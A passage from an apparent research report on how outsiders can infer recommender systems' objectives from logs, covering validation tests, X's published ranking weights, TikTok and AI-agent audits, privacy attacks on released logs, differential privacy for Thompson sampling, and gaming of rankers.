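The weakest test uses a simulated learner and invented data. Researchers pick the rewards, hide them from the observer, run a textbook algorithm and measure how close the observer's estimates are to the true rewards. A method that fails has a fault in its mathematics or its code. The test is easy to pass because the observer usually knows the learner's formula and nothing else affects the learner's choices.

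A simulated learner on public data is a somewhat harder test. Real film ratings are patchy, and the features of films overlap in ways that researchers would be unlikely to invent. But the learner is still a textbook algorithm, and the researchers usually have to simulate the users' responses as well.

A deployed policy with a documented reward, such as ZOZOTOWN's Thompson sampler, is a much better test. The company's engineers wrote the learner for their own purposes, the clicks came from real customers, and demand may have shifted during the week.

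The most demanding test uses a platform that has published its ranking rule, as X has. The observer would have to recover a mixture of many predicted responses from a feed that filters and business rules also shape. The true objective is less certain in this test, because outsiders must rely on X's statement that it runs the published code.

| Test | What the researchers know | Papers that used it |
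|---|---|---|
| Simulated learner, invented data | The algorithm and the rewards | Guo and colleagues; Petriconi and colleagues; Ramponi and colleagues; Sivakumar and colleagues |
| Simulated learner, public data | The algorithm, and usually the rewards | Guha and colleagues; Xu, Shen and colleagues; Hüyük and colleagues (seven simulated agents) |
| Deployed policy, documented reward | That the reward was clicks | None of the above |
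| Published ranking rule | The weights, if the published code is current | None of the above |

Guo and colleagues' battery study falls between the first two rows, because they fitted their invented rewards partly to real experiments.

The table has no row for Hüyük and colleagues' analysis of liver allocation because it used real decisions, and nobody knows the true weights behind them. The estimated change coincides with the introduction of a new scoring system in 2002, which gives some support for the direction of the change but can't confirm its size. A method that estimated the rise at half its true value would have matched the date just as well.

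### The test that Open Bandit allows

The third test is possible with Open Bandit because ZOZOTOWN ran a Thompson sampler and a random policy side by side. An objective inferred from the sampler's choices can be checked against clicks on the random policy's choices.

The observer would first delete the clicks from the sampler's rows, leaving the items, positions, times and propensities. If the propensities stay constant all week, the observer has only one set of probabilities to work from and must estimate how often the sampler had shown each item before.

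Turning the probabilities into click rates with Petriconi and colleagues' inversion takes some care, because the uncertainty of a click rate depends on the rate itself. But an observer can solve for both at once. Suppose the threshold that stands in for the best item is a click rate of 0.50%, and the sampler has shown a coat 10,000 times and now picks it with probability 2.3%. Under the normal version of the formula, the coat's estimated click rate must be two standard deviations below the threshold:

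rate = 0.0050 − 2 × √(rate / 10,000)

Only a rate of about 0.38% satisfies this equation. The threshold can't be determined from the choices, so the observer could set it to make the average estimate equal the random policy's overall click rate of 0.35%. This uses one number from the answer but no information about individual items. A full version would also have to account for the sampler filling three positions at once.

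The observer then compares the estimates with each item's click rate under the random policy. These measured rates are themselves noisy. Kim's count of random impressions implies only about 20 clicks in the first position for each of the 80 items in the all-items campaign, and chance alone gives a count of 20 an error of about 22%. If the items' true click rates had a standard deviation of 30% of the average, even perfect estimates would have a correlation of only about 0.80 with the measured rates. Pooling all three positions would raise that maximum to about 0.92. A correlation of 0.75 in the first position would therefore be an excellent result.

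Open Bandit can also be used to test whether a method identifies the right objective. The data include item prices, so the observer can check whether the inferred values are better explained by click rate or by revenue, calculated as click rate multiplied by price. ZOZOTOWN's sampler learned from clicks, so a method whose values better match revenue has failed, even if its correlation is high.

Restoring the deleted clicks at the end would help explain a failure. If the estimates match the clicks the sampler received but not the random policy's click rates, the observer correctly inferred the sampler's learned click rates, but those rates were wrong. If the estimates match neither, the fault probably lies in the inversion or the simulated propensities.

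Success on this test would still be a modest result, because the sampler ignored user features, chose from a short, fixed list of items, and had a single number as its reward. But a method that can't recover clicks as the objective here shouldn't be trusted to identify the objective of a video feed. None of the papers in the table ran this test or a similar one on another deployed learner.

### X's published ranking rule

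Until August 2026, X's code was of little use for checking inferred objectives. In the 2025 release, Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights that all had a default value of 0.0, because X set the real values elsewhere. Readers could see which responses X predicted, but not which ones it rewarded.

The release also included code that no longer ran. In 2023, X multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 these boosts were either gone or remained only in unused code, and the checkmark was one input to a ranking model that the release didn't include. An analyst who tested a method against the old multipliers would have rejected it even if it had inferred the current objective correctly.

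The August release included the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link and −234 for a report. Each second of predicted viewing adds 0.004, while a separate prediction of whether the user will pause at all has zero weight.

These weights are easy to misread because each one multiplies a predicted probability, so a rare response needs a large weight to have much effect. Suppose X predicts a 5% chance of a like, a 0.5% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. The like and the reply each add 0.025 to the score, and the report subtracts 0.023. The three predictions change the score by similar amounts, although their weights differ by a factor of up to 468. According to the walk-through, the code lists the typical frequency of each action as one reason for the sizes of the weights.

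Some people compared the weights directly and drew firmer conclusions than the weights support. The formula contains no count of past likes or reports, so it doesn't support the popular claim that a single report cancels 468 likes. The trade publication Social Media Today repeated Business Insider's interpretation that the system focuses primarily on driving shares, since copying a link has 40 times the weight of a like. But if users copy links one-fortieth as often as they like posts, the two responses contribute the same amount on average.

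Changes in the weights need the same caution. By Mick's readings, the penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% between August and December, which Mick describes as a higher cost. But the weight on a like rose by 42%, and the weight on copying a link stayed the same. So the penalty fell from 86 to 79 times the weight on a like, but rose from 2.2 to 2.8 times the weight on copying a link. Whether X now puts more weight on avoiding unwelcome posts depends on whether the penalty is compared with likes or with copied links. Only these ratios affect the order of the feed, so they are all an observer could recover.

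### Using X's rule to test an observer

The order of two posts limits the ratio between two weights. Suppose X predicts these responses, and everything else about the posts is equal:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the August weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 3% | 0.200 |
| D | 30% | 0.5% | 0.175 |

C ranks above D only if a reply's weight is more than 8 times a like's. An observer who knew the predictions and saw C ranked above D would conclude that the ratio exceeds 8, and with many such pairs would get close to the true value of 10.

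If C comes from an account the user doesn't follow, X multiplies C's score by 0.75, which reduces it to 0.150, and D ranks first. An observer who didn't know about the discount would conclude that the ratio is below 8. According to the walk-through, the same discount applies to replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow, so separating posts by whether the user follows the account wouldn't fully solve the problem.

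Several other adjustments would mislead an observer who fitted a single set of weights. The reply weight rises from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other, so an observer who assumed one value would estimate something in between. An author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%. X also occasionally moves a little-seen post up regardless of its score. The system that inserts advertisements can reorder the remaining posts to place each advertisement beside suitable content. A user who refreshes within three minutes may get posts from the same scored list, so two feeds collected a minute apart shouldn't count as independent evidence.

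Researchers could run the test without X's cooperation. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* that outsiders can run the ranker themselves. A team could feed it posts and user histories, pass only the resulting order to an observer, and compare the weights the observer infers with the published ones, which the team would know were used because it ran the code itself. The team could then apply the method to feeds from X's live service, where the observer wouldn't have the candidate sets or X's current predictions.

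Li and Gao have already rebuilt X's 2023 rule for a different purpose: to simulate how posts linking to unreliable websites spread, using posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights barely narrowed the difference in exposure between reliable and unreliable sources, and sometimes widened it. Holding back posts that X expected to draw few replies or quotes narrowed it considerably. If real feeds behave the same way, an auditor who measures only unreliable posts' exposure will struggle to tell one set of weights from another.

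A published rule also goes out of date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that platforms change such weights often, and that Twitter had already updated the file containing its 2023 formula once since releasing it. In December 2026, Mick reported that X had begun checking for labels on posts that fish for replies, and that, according to X, these posts get no credit for predicted replies. One switch that controls this is missing from the public code, so Mick couldn't confirm that the change was live.

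X's release discloses a ranking rule and its factors, but not the company's reasons for choosing them.

### Donated viewing histories from TikTok

Most platforms have no published rule, so researchers collect what users see. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used histories from 347 people who had requested their data from TikTok under EU law and donated it. The study analysed the first 1,000 videos shown to each of the 220 people with long enough histories.

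The researchers labelled a video "exploit" if it met at least one of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a video the user had recently liked or watched to the end, or having the same creator as a recent video. They labelled everything else "explore". A little over half the videos counted as exploit, compared with 31% for five automated accounts that behaved at random and 20% when the researchers shuffled videos between users. Allowing for that 20%, they conclude that TikTok exploited users' interests in 30% to 50% of its recommendations.

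The two baselines make the paper stronger than most outside measurements, because they show that hashtags often match by accident. But the labels don't correspond to exploration and exploitation in a bandit. TikTok might recommend a cookery video because similar users loved it, but the video would count as exploration if it shared no hashtag or creator with earlier videos. A football video by an unknown creator would count as exploitation if the user had just liked another football video, even if TikTok was showing it as an experiment. The 30% to 50% figure therefore reflects how well hashtags match, which makes it a poor basis for setting a learner's exploration rate.

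The researchers also asked what drives personalisation. They compared the users with the highest exploit shares to those with the lowest:

| | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos the user liked | 3% | 14% |
| Videos from creators the user followed | 2% | 30% |
| Average share of a video watched | 84% | 93% |

The researchers conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers. The argument is partly circular, because likes and follows are among the conditions that define an exploit video. Suppose TikTok ignored likes and showed everyone random videos, and any two videos had a 2% chance of sharing a hashtag. The researchers looked back over 50 videos, so a user who liked 3% of videos would have one or two recent likes for a new video to match by accident, and about 3% of videos would count as exploit videos on this condition. A user who liked 14% would have seven recent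 likes, and about 13% of videos would count. The second user's feed would look four times as personalised, even though neither feed was personalised. The shuffled baseline doesn't remove this effect, because it is averaged over all users rather than calculated separately for each quarter of users.

Automated accounts avoid the problem, since researchers decide what each account likes. Vombatkere and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Boeker and Urman that used such accounts and also found that follows influenced recommendations most, with likes second. They also cite a Wall Street Journal investigation that used more than 100 accounts and found that viewing time alone strongly affected the recommendations.

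These experiments are evidence about which signals affect TikTok's ranking, but not about the system's reward. A system rewarded only for viewing time could still change an account's feed when the account started liking videos, because it could use likes to predict viewing time.

### Accounts run by AI agents

Simple automated accounts follow fixed scripts, such as liking every second video. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the scripts with a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They created 14 personas from US census data and a survey of political types, and ran 80 X accounts for each, or 1,120 in total. The model used each post's text to select whether the account would like the post, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

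The accounts ran from 5 November 2024, the day of the US presidential election, to 28 November. Each had eight daily sessions of about ten minutes, half on the For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts in reverse chronological order. They recorded more than 200,000 post impressions. The table gives the relative change in how common each type of post was on For You compared with Following.

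| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Change, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1% | −1.4% | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0% |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |

The increase in toxic posts was from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%. Three of the small negative figures could be due to chance: the −6.1% and −1.4% for left-leaning posts, and the −4.0% for toxic posts.

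Several objectives could produce these effects. X might reward predicted replies, and toxic posts might attract more of them. It might reward time on the app, with the same result. Someone might also have raised the scores of particular authors by hand. The For You feed includes posts from strangers, which the Following feed doesn't, so some of the difference could come from the pool of posts rather than their ranking. The August 2026 weights can't be used to determine which explanation is right, because X published them almost two years after the experiment.

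A second part of the experiment comes closer to identifying ranking factors. Within each persona, a quarter of the accounts kept the original profile, and the rest differed from it in displayed age, the gender suggested by the name, or the location of the internet connection. The instructions to the model stayed the same, so any systematic difference in the feeds had to start with X's response to the profile. This is a clear advantage over studies of real users, where older people also behave differently from younger ones.

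Averaged over all personas, the changes had almost no effect. Only 2 of 18 estimates passed the 5% significance threshold, and neither remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For individual personas, 26 of 252 estimates passed the 5% threshold, compared with about 13 expected by chance. For all six outcomes measured, joint tests rejected the hypothesis that profiles made no difference. The evidence suggests that X responds to some profile signals for some kinds of user, but it doesn't establish which signals matter for which users. Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

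New accounts may also get unusual feeds in the weeks after an election. The model's choice of which posts to like could affect the first set of results too, because X uses an account's likes to decide what to show it. If GPT-4o liked angry posts more often than a real person with the same views would, X would have shown it more of them.

Experiments with real users can also measure how a feed affects their opinions. *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (Nature Asia, 2026) describes research with nearly 5,000 X users suggesting that switching on the For You feed moved political opinions in a conservative direction, and that the shift remained after people returned to a chronological feed. This matters a great deal for public policy but provides even less information about the recommender's objective, because a change of opinion depends on the readers as well as on the ranking.

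### Recognising the type of recommender

Guidotti, Patania and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this?*, try to infer from users' behaviour what kind of recommender a platform uses, without seeing any recommendations. For each candidate type, they simulate what it would have shown, train a model to predict users' behaviour from those simulated recommendations, and measure how well it predicts. They select the type that gives the best predictions.

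The researchers tested the idea on networks of academic co-authors, which stand in for social media. The possibilities they considered included no recommender, one that suggests the most popular papers, one that suggests popular papers on an author's usual topics, and LightGCN, a widely used system that finds patterns in who interacted with what. They generated artificial behaviour under each possibility and checked whether the method could identify which one had produced it.

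In most cases the matching candidate gave the best predictions. Only a reference model ever did better, because it used information about the future, which no real recommender could have. The paper describes the accuracy as high but gives no figures. For some candidates, the number of co-authors was simulated so poorly that the researchers used the real numbers instead, which made the artificial data partly real.

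This test belongs in the second row of the table of tests because the recommenders were simulated and the network was real. The method compares candidates, so it can choose only from its own list. It also identifies a recommender's type, which is neither its objective nor a ranking factor. A shop could train LightGCN on clicks or on purchases, and recognising LightGCN wouldn't show which.

### Judging a claim about a system's objective

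Someone who reads that a platform "optimises for outrage" or "maximises watch time" can ask five things.

1. Has the method ever recovered a known answer, and did the researchers set that answer themselves? It also matters whether they recovered the learner's weights or only predicted its choices.

2. What would the method find in a log with nothing to find? A fifth of the videos in shuffled TikTok histories counted as personalised. A good paper also compares its method with a trivial one, such as assuming that the system values most whatever it shows most.

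3. Did the inferred objective predict choices that the researchers hadn't used to fit it? Dated changes are useful here. X's cut in the reply weight between its 2023 and August 2026 versions gives an observer with logs from both periods a definite change to detect, provided the observer commits to an estimate before looking up the weights.

4. Which rival objectives did the researchers try, and how close did the runner-up come? If watch time predicts 71% of held-out choices and advertising revenue predicts 70%, the log hasn't separated them.

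5. Does the answer change if the researchers assume a different learning algorithm? An analyst who gets clicks by assuming a Thompson sampler and revenue by assuming an upper confidence bound learner has learned that the conclusion depends on the assumption. Outsiders should run at least two versions and publish both results.

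## What action logs reveal about users and how to limit it

Sharing an action log can compromise users' privacy even after their clicks have been deleted. A personalised system chooses what to show partly based on those clicks, so anyone who can infer the system's estimates from its choices also learns about the user's tastes. A method that works well for auditing a platform can therefore also reveal private information about the people in the log.

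### How choices give away deleted clicks

Suppose a video app runs a separate Thompson sampler for each user and uses the share of each video watched as the reward. It has shown one user 99 videos about debt and 99 about alcohol addiction, so the sampler's uncertainty about each topic is 0.1. In the next batch of 200 recommendations, it picks debt 160 times and alcohol 40 times. The company then deletes every viewing time and publishes the log.

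An observer can still apply the exact formula for a Thompson sampler with two items. A share of 80% corresponds to 0.84 standard deviations, and multiplying this by the combined uncertainty of the two estimates, 0.14, gives a gap of 0.12. The app therefore estimates that this user watches about 12 percentage points more of a debt video than of an alcohol video. Allowing for chance in the 200 choices, the gap is roughly 0.09 to 0.15. The observer can't tell from this whether the user watches much of either, but a neutral topic in the same log, such as the weather, would give a comparison.

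An auditor wants to know the size of the gap, while an employer or insurer might care only about its direction. If the app had picked debt 198 times out of 200, the size would be hard to measure, but it would be clear which topic the app expected this user to watch. Near-certain choices are therefore strong evidence about a user, even though they are poor evidence about the platform's rewards.

Most real feeds learn about each user partly from other users. An app may recommend debt videos because similar people watched them, in which case the observer has recovered a prediction about the user, which could do harm even if it is false. Petriconi and colleagues warn that the gaps their method recovers may reveal sensitive preferences, and they leave open how inverting an algorithm relates to formal privacy guarantees.

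### Inferring tastes and traits from what people see

Even public recommendations that name no user can reveal individual behaviour. *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) studied lists such as "customers who bought this also bought". The attacker already knows some of a person's purchases and watches the lists for those items. If another item rises in many of the lists at about the same time, the person has probably just bought it.

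They tested a version of this on Hunch, a recommendation site that published how often pairs of answers to its personal questions went together. For eight simulated users, the attacker knew 30 answers each and tried to infer 10 more. The attack got 73.75% right, compared with 33.75% for a predictor that guessed from what people with similar answers usually say. That predictor is a good baseline because it separates what leaked about one person from what anyone could guess about people like them. On LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing books, the attacker could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy or 6 with 90% accuracy. In a larger simulation with Netflix ratings, the attack recovered 4.5% of active users' transactions at 90% accuracy. Obscure items were easier to infer because one purchase moves them further up a list.

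Language models have since made it easy to infer personal traits from a log of impressions. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used 435,314 Facebook advertisements that 891 Australian volunteers had seen. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the content of the advertisements, but no click data, and asked it to guess six of the volunteers' traits. The table compares its accuracy with that of random guesses drawn from each trait's distribution in the Australian population.

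| Trait | Population-based guess | Model | Model, with the order of ads shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 49.9% | 74.9% | 70.4% |
| Age band | 14.9% | 41.2% | 38.0% |
| Education | 26.6% | 44.9% | 43.5% |
| Employment | 46.9% | 62.0% | 61.4% |
| Party preference | 19.9% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Income band | 8.3% | 9.1% | 10.3% |

Some of these baselines are too easy to beat because the volunteers differed from the population. Only 36% of them had the gender that is more common in the census, so always guessing the other gender would have been right about 64% of the time. Always guessing full-time work would have been right for 57% of volunteers on employment. The model still did better than both, though by much less than the margins in the table. Some of the signal may also come from advertisers' choice of audience rather than from what Facebook learned from clicks.

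### Detecting whether a system used someone's data

A *membership inference attack* is an attempt to find out whether a system was trained on a particular person's data. The answer is sensitive if, for example, everyone in the training data had the same illness. People could also use such an attack to check whether a company has used their data without permission.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that infers whether a recommender was trained on a person's data, assuming the attacker can see that person's history and recommendations. The attacker trains a stand-in recommender on similar data, learns how closely its recommendations match the histories of people inside and outside its training data, and applies that pattern to the real system. On Amazon music data, the attack reached an AUC of 0.987. AUC is the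 chance that the attack scores a random person in the training data above a random person outside it, and guessing gives 0.5.

The setting made the attack much easier than it would usually be. Members received personal recommendations, while non-members received a list of the most popular items, so the attacker only had to recognise that list. On a real platform, a non-member may be someone with a long history who opted out of training but still gets personal recommendations.

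Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference Recommendation based Membership Inference Attack against Hybrid-based Recommender Systems*, attacked systems that give everyone personal recommendations. They queried the system twice for each person, once with the person's history and attributes and once with only attributes, such as age and occupation. They then calculated

score = distance from the recommendations to the history / distance from the recommendations to the attribute-only recommendations

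A score below 1 marks the person as a member. If the distances are 2 and 5, the score is 0.4. On MovieLens-1M, this test was right 93.4% of the time against one recommender and 83.8% against another. Two older attacks were right between 50% and 55% of the time, about the same as guessing. They were at a disadvantage, though, because their stand-in recommenders had to learn from job advertisements instead of films.

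This attack requires live access to the recommender, because a published log doesn't allow the second query. Someone who releases a log therefore has less reason to worry about membership than about the user traits or identities the log could reveal.

### Finding a person in a released log

*Re-identification* means working out which record in a supposedly anonymous dataset belongs to a known person. This is possible because combinations of items are rare. Suppose a log covers a million users, and one of them mentions online four videos that the app recommended, each shown to 1% of users. If the app's choices were independent, the expected number of other users who match all four would be 1,000,000 × 0.01⁴, or 0.01. The person's record would almost certainly be the only match, and anyone who found it could see everything else the app had shown them.

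The classic case is the Netflix Prize dataset, which contained anonymous film ratings from 500,000 subscribers. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, matched it with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database and identified the records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences. Their method works even if the attacker's information contains some errors.

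AI agents can now identify some people from their search histories. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) gave a Gemini agent web access and 40 histories from search logs AOL released. The agent identified 10 people and corroborated each identity from public sources. The researchers had removed histories in which people searched for their own names, but they chose these 40 for their repeated mentions of the same places, jobs or interests. The 25% success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how many people an agent could identify in the full logs.

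Two papers from November 2026 reach different conclusions about search data anonymised for the EU's Digital Markets Act. In *Anonymous in Name Only*, about 44% of Google's search records were unique, and the researchers linked dozens of them to public profiles or to each other, in some cases reconstructing where a person had travelled. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* found that identifying someone did not usually expose a wider search history, because the testers could reconnect only small groups of short sessions. Both findings can be true because a unique record may not lead to a name, and one that does may cover only a few searches. Action logs lack the most direct clues, since they contain no text that users typed, but they often keep long histories under one user number, which makes a successful match more damaging.

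Replacing titles with numbers helps little if the log keeps detailed item features. Many recommenders represent an item's description as an *embedding*, a long list of numbers produced by a language model. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tried to identify 5,000 films from embeddings of their plots, using descriptions written by another model. They measured success as the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct film's place in the attacker's list of guesses. An average of 1 would mean that the correct film always came first, and the results ranged from 0.61 to 0.73, depending on the embedding model. An attacker who has identified the films may need to know only a few of a person's ratings to find that person's record. Removing names and other identifying details from the plots lowered the average to between 0.32 and 0.37 but also made recommendations worse.

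### Measuring the loss of privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change what a system does. Take two histories that are identical except for one response, such as a click. A randomised system is ε-differentially private if, for every possible output,

probability with one history ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. A common variant adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which allows for rare outputs that break the limit.

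Suppose one click raises the probability that a system shows an item from 0.20 to 0.30. The ratio is 1.5, so ε must be at least ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and higher if the click affects other items more. If the click has the same effect in each of 20 rounds, the losses add up to as much as 8.1. An observer who saw the item in all 20 rounds would have evidence favouring a click by about 3,300 to one.

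That is the worst case. If the user did click, the system would show the item about 6 times in 20 rounds, and the 14 rounds without it would count as evidence against a click. Together, the 20 rounds would favour a click by only 1.8 to one, so an observer who began with even odds would put the probability of a click at 64%. Differential privacy has to cover the worst case, so a large ε allows the possibility that an ordinary log reveals much but doesn't prove it.

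### Why Thompson sampling counts as private

The randomness that Thompson sampling uses to explore also partly hides individual responses. Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, prove that the ordinary algorithm is differentially private without modification. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2018) gave an earlier result of this kind in *On The Differential Privacy of Thompson Sampling With Gaussian Prior*.

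The proof of Ou and colleagues assumes normally distributed beliefs and rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker sees only the sequence of items, and the two histories being compared differ in a single reward. If the learner has shown an item n times, changing one of its rewards moves the item's estimated reward by at most 1/(n + 1). The learner's random draw around that estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1). The shift is therefore at most 1/√(n + 1) standard deviations, which is 0.71 after one showing and 0.1 after 99.

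Ou and colleagues state the guarantee as *Gaussian differential privacy*. A system has a privacy level of η if telling the two histories apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean η, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the two histories are equally likely beforehand, an attacker guesses correctly at most 64% of the time when η is 0.71, and at most 52% when it is 0.1.

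The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. For T rounds, η is √(T/2). After 20 rounds it is 3.2, which allows an attacker to be right 94% of the time. After 100,000 rounds it is 224, or 316 under the more cautious formula used in the paper's experiments. Both figures are far too high to offer practical protection. The true leak may be much smaller, because the formula treats every round as if the learner had shown the item only once before.

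The guarantee also covers only one reward, whereas a user's taste affects many. In the debt example, changing all 99 viewing times for debt videos could move the estimate by 0.99, nearly ten times its uncertainty. Randomness the size of that uncertainty can hide whether the user finished one video, but not whether they generally watch videos about debt. A system can therefore be differentially private even though an observer can infer its gaps.

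In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) report an experiment that supports the same conclusion. They trained privacy-protected agents in 24 simulated grid worlds and used inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the rewards. The error was about the same at every ε they tried and in runs with no protection. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because if most of the error arose from many rewards fitting the same behaviour, adding noise would have made little difference anyway.

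Privacy guarantees for contextual bandits also leave out the user's own round, because a useful recommendation has to depend on the person who receives it. The guarantee in *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) limits what other people's recommendations reveal about the user, but it doesn't cover the user's own rows if a company publishes them.

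### What each protection costs

| Protection | Cost to the user | Cost to the platform | Cost to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the system's choices | More poor recommendations | Lost reward | Needs more data and the size of the noise |
| Noise in the released log | None in the feed | Little | Needs more data and the size of the noise |
| Larger batches | Slower response to new interests | Lost reward | Fewer snapshots of the system's estimates |
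| Aggregation | Some remaining risk if releases are frequent | Little | Loses individual histories |
| Restricted access | Has to trust the people with access | Staff and secure computers | Harder for others to check the results |

Ou and colleagues have the learner show every item b times before it starts choosing, and multiply the variance of its random draws by c. This lowers η to √(T / (c(b + 1))). To reach an η of 1 over 100,000 rounds with five items, a platform could set b to 999 and c to 100. The initial showings would take about 5,000 rounds, and the limit on later regret would be 100 times as high. *Connecting Thompson Sampling and UCB* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a better trade-off between privacy and regret. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the basic setting of its algorithm gives an η of about 18 over 100,000 rounds. In the most private setting, η no longer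 grows with the number of rounds, but the limit on regret is about 12 times as high.

Noise can hamper an attacker much more than an auditor. If c were 100 in the debt example, the app would pick debt only 53% of the time. An attacker with 200 choices would estimate a gap of 0.12 with a standard error of about 0.125, and so would learn almost nothing about this user. An auditor who averaged the same estimate over 10,000 users would have a standard error of about 0.001. The auditor would need to know c, though, because assuming the usual value of 1 would make every gap look a tenth of its true size.

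A platform can also randomise the log without changing its feed. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) treats random exploration as a privacy mechanism, and the same arithmetic applies to a log. Suppose there are two items and the platform replaces 10% of entries with a random choice between them. Each entry is then correct 95% of the time, and the privacy loss, ε, is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. An item with a true share of 80% has a logged share of 77%, but an auditor who knows the 10% rate can correct for this. Replacing half the entries lowers ε to 1.1. Privacy losses add up over a long history, so this method protects a single recommendation better than it protects a user's long-term tastes.

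Noise has to be strong to stop a good attack. When Chi and colleagues added noise to users' histories, one attack's success rate fell from 91% to 80% at ε = 1 and to 51% at ε = 0.1, where the noise is stronger. They didn't measure how the noise affected the recommendations. Princeton CITP's *You Might Also Like* (2011) concluded that the technology of the time could not guarantee both privacy and acceptable recommendations, and the film embeddings show that this conflict remains.

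Larger batches protect users' privacy only if they mix many people's responses. Calandrino and colleagues' attack worked better on questions that few people were answering, since one person's answer then made up more of each update. If a system learns about each user separately, larger batches make that user's tastes easier to estimate, just as they help an auditor.

Aggregation replaces individual rows with totals, such as how often a company showed each video to each age group every day. This hides individual histories, but frequent releases can still expose people, as the changing lists on Hunch and LibraryThing did. Auditors also can no longer separate users with opposite tastes. A less drastic option is to give each user a new number every day, which makes long histories hard to rebuild but prevents an auditor from following what the system learns about one person. Removing the order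 of impressions is a poor tradeoff because it destroys the timing that auditors need to study an upper confidence bound learner, while shuffling barely reduced the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' guesses.

With restricted access, the full log stays on a secure computer, auditors run their analysis there, and only the results leave. Adding noise to the results can then protect a user's whole history. Suppose an auditor wants the average gap between two topics over 10,000 users, and each user's gap must lie between −1 and 1. Replacing all of one user's data changes the average by at most 0.0002. A standard method, the *Laplace mechanism*, achieves an ε of 0.1 by adding noise with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which would hardly affect an average gap of 0.12. Each question adds to the privacy loss, though, and 100 such questions would bring the total ε to 10. Auditors would therefore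 have to choose their questions carefully and couldn't freely explore the log for objectives they hadn't thought of.

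## Gaming, copying and public oversight

Creators and sellers, like auditors, would like to know what a recommender rewards, because they want more exposure. Rivals would like to know so that they can build a system that works as well. Both groups can manage with less information than auditors need. A creator only needs to know which changes to a post will raise its score, and a rival only needs to predict what the system will show. An analysis too weak to establish a platform's objective may therefore still be good enough for gaming or copying its recommender.

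### Creators and sellers

Suppose an app scores posts by their predicted likes and replies, and a creator has inferred that a reply counts about ten times as much as a like. Ending every post with a question would raise the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 1.5% and lower the predicted chance of a like from 10% to 8%. The 0.5-point gain in replies counts as much as a 5-point gain in likes, which outweighs the 2-point loss, so the question would raise the post's score. It would do so as long as a reply counts more than four times as much as a like, so the creator needs only a rough estimate. The creator also doesn't need to know whether the company values replies for themselves or because they keep people on the app.

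There are signs that people do this. The December measure against posts that fish for replies, which Mick reported, suggests that X considers them a problem, but it doesn't show how many extra views they got. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the marketplace AliExpress finds it increasingly hard to tell fake reviews from genuine ones because of generative AI. But fake reviews also persuade shoppers directly, so sellers would have a reason to buy them even if they didn't affect ranking.

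Sellers may not need to infer the recommender's objective to adapt to it. In simulations by Xu, Lee and Tan, pricing algorithms adapted simply by learning which prices were profitable.

### Users who steer feeds

Users also have reasons to adapt their behavior. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model a platform and a user as players in a repeated game. The platform commits to an algorithm, and the user then decides how to respond to its recommendations. A naive user does whatever is best at that moment, while a strategic user also considers what the platform will learn and might skip an enjoyable gossip video to avoid getting ten more. The paper cites a later lab experiment in which over half of the participants consciously acted strategically in this way.

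Strategic behaviour by users can help the platform when their interests are close enough to its own, because it gives the platform cues it would otherwise miss. But it also makes the data less useful for predicting what people would do under a different algorithm. For example, a user who skips a gossip video to avoid being shown more of them might watch it to the end if the app stopped learning from skips.

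This is also a problem for auditors. An auditor who uses a lab panel to estimate what other recommendations would have earned will overestimate gossip's value to the app, because panel members can click on gossip without affecting their own feeds. Randomly inserting items into the app's own feed is safer, since users respond to them under the algorithm being audited.

Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 41%, and the figure counts attempts, whether or not they worked.

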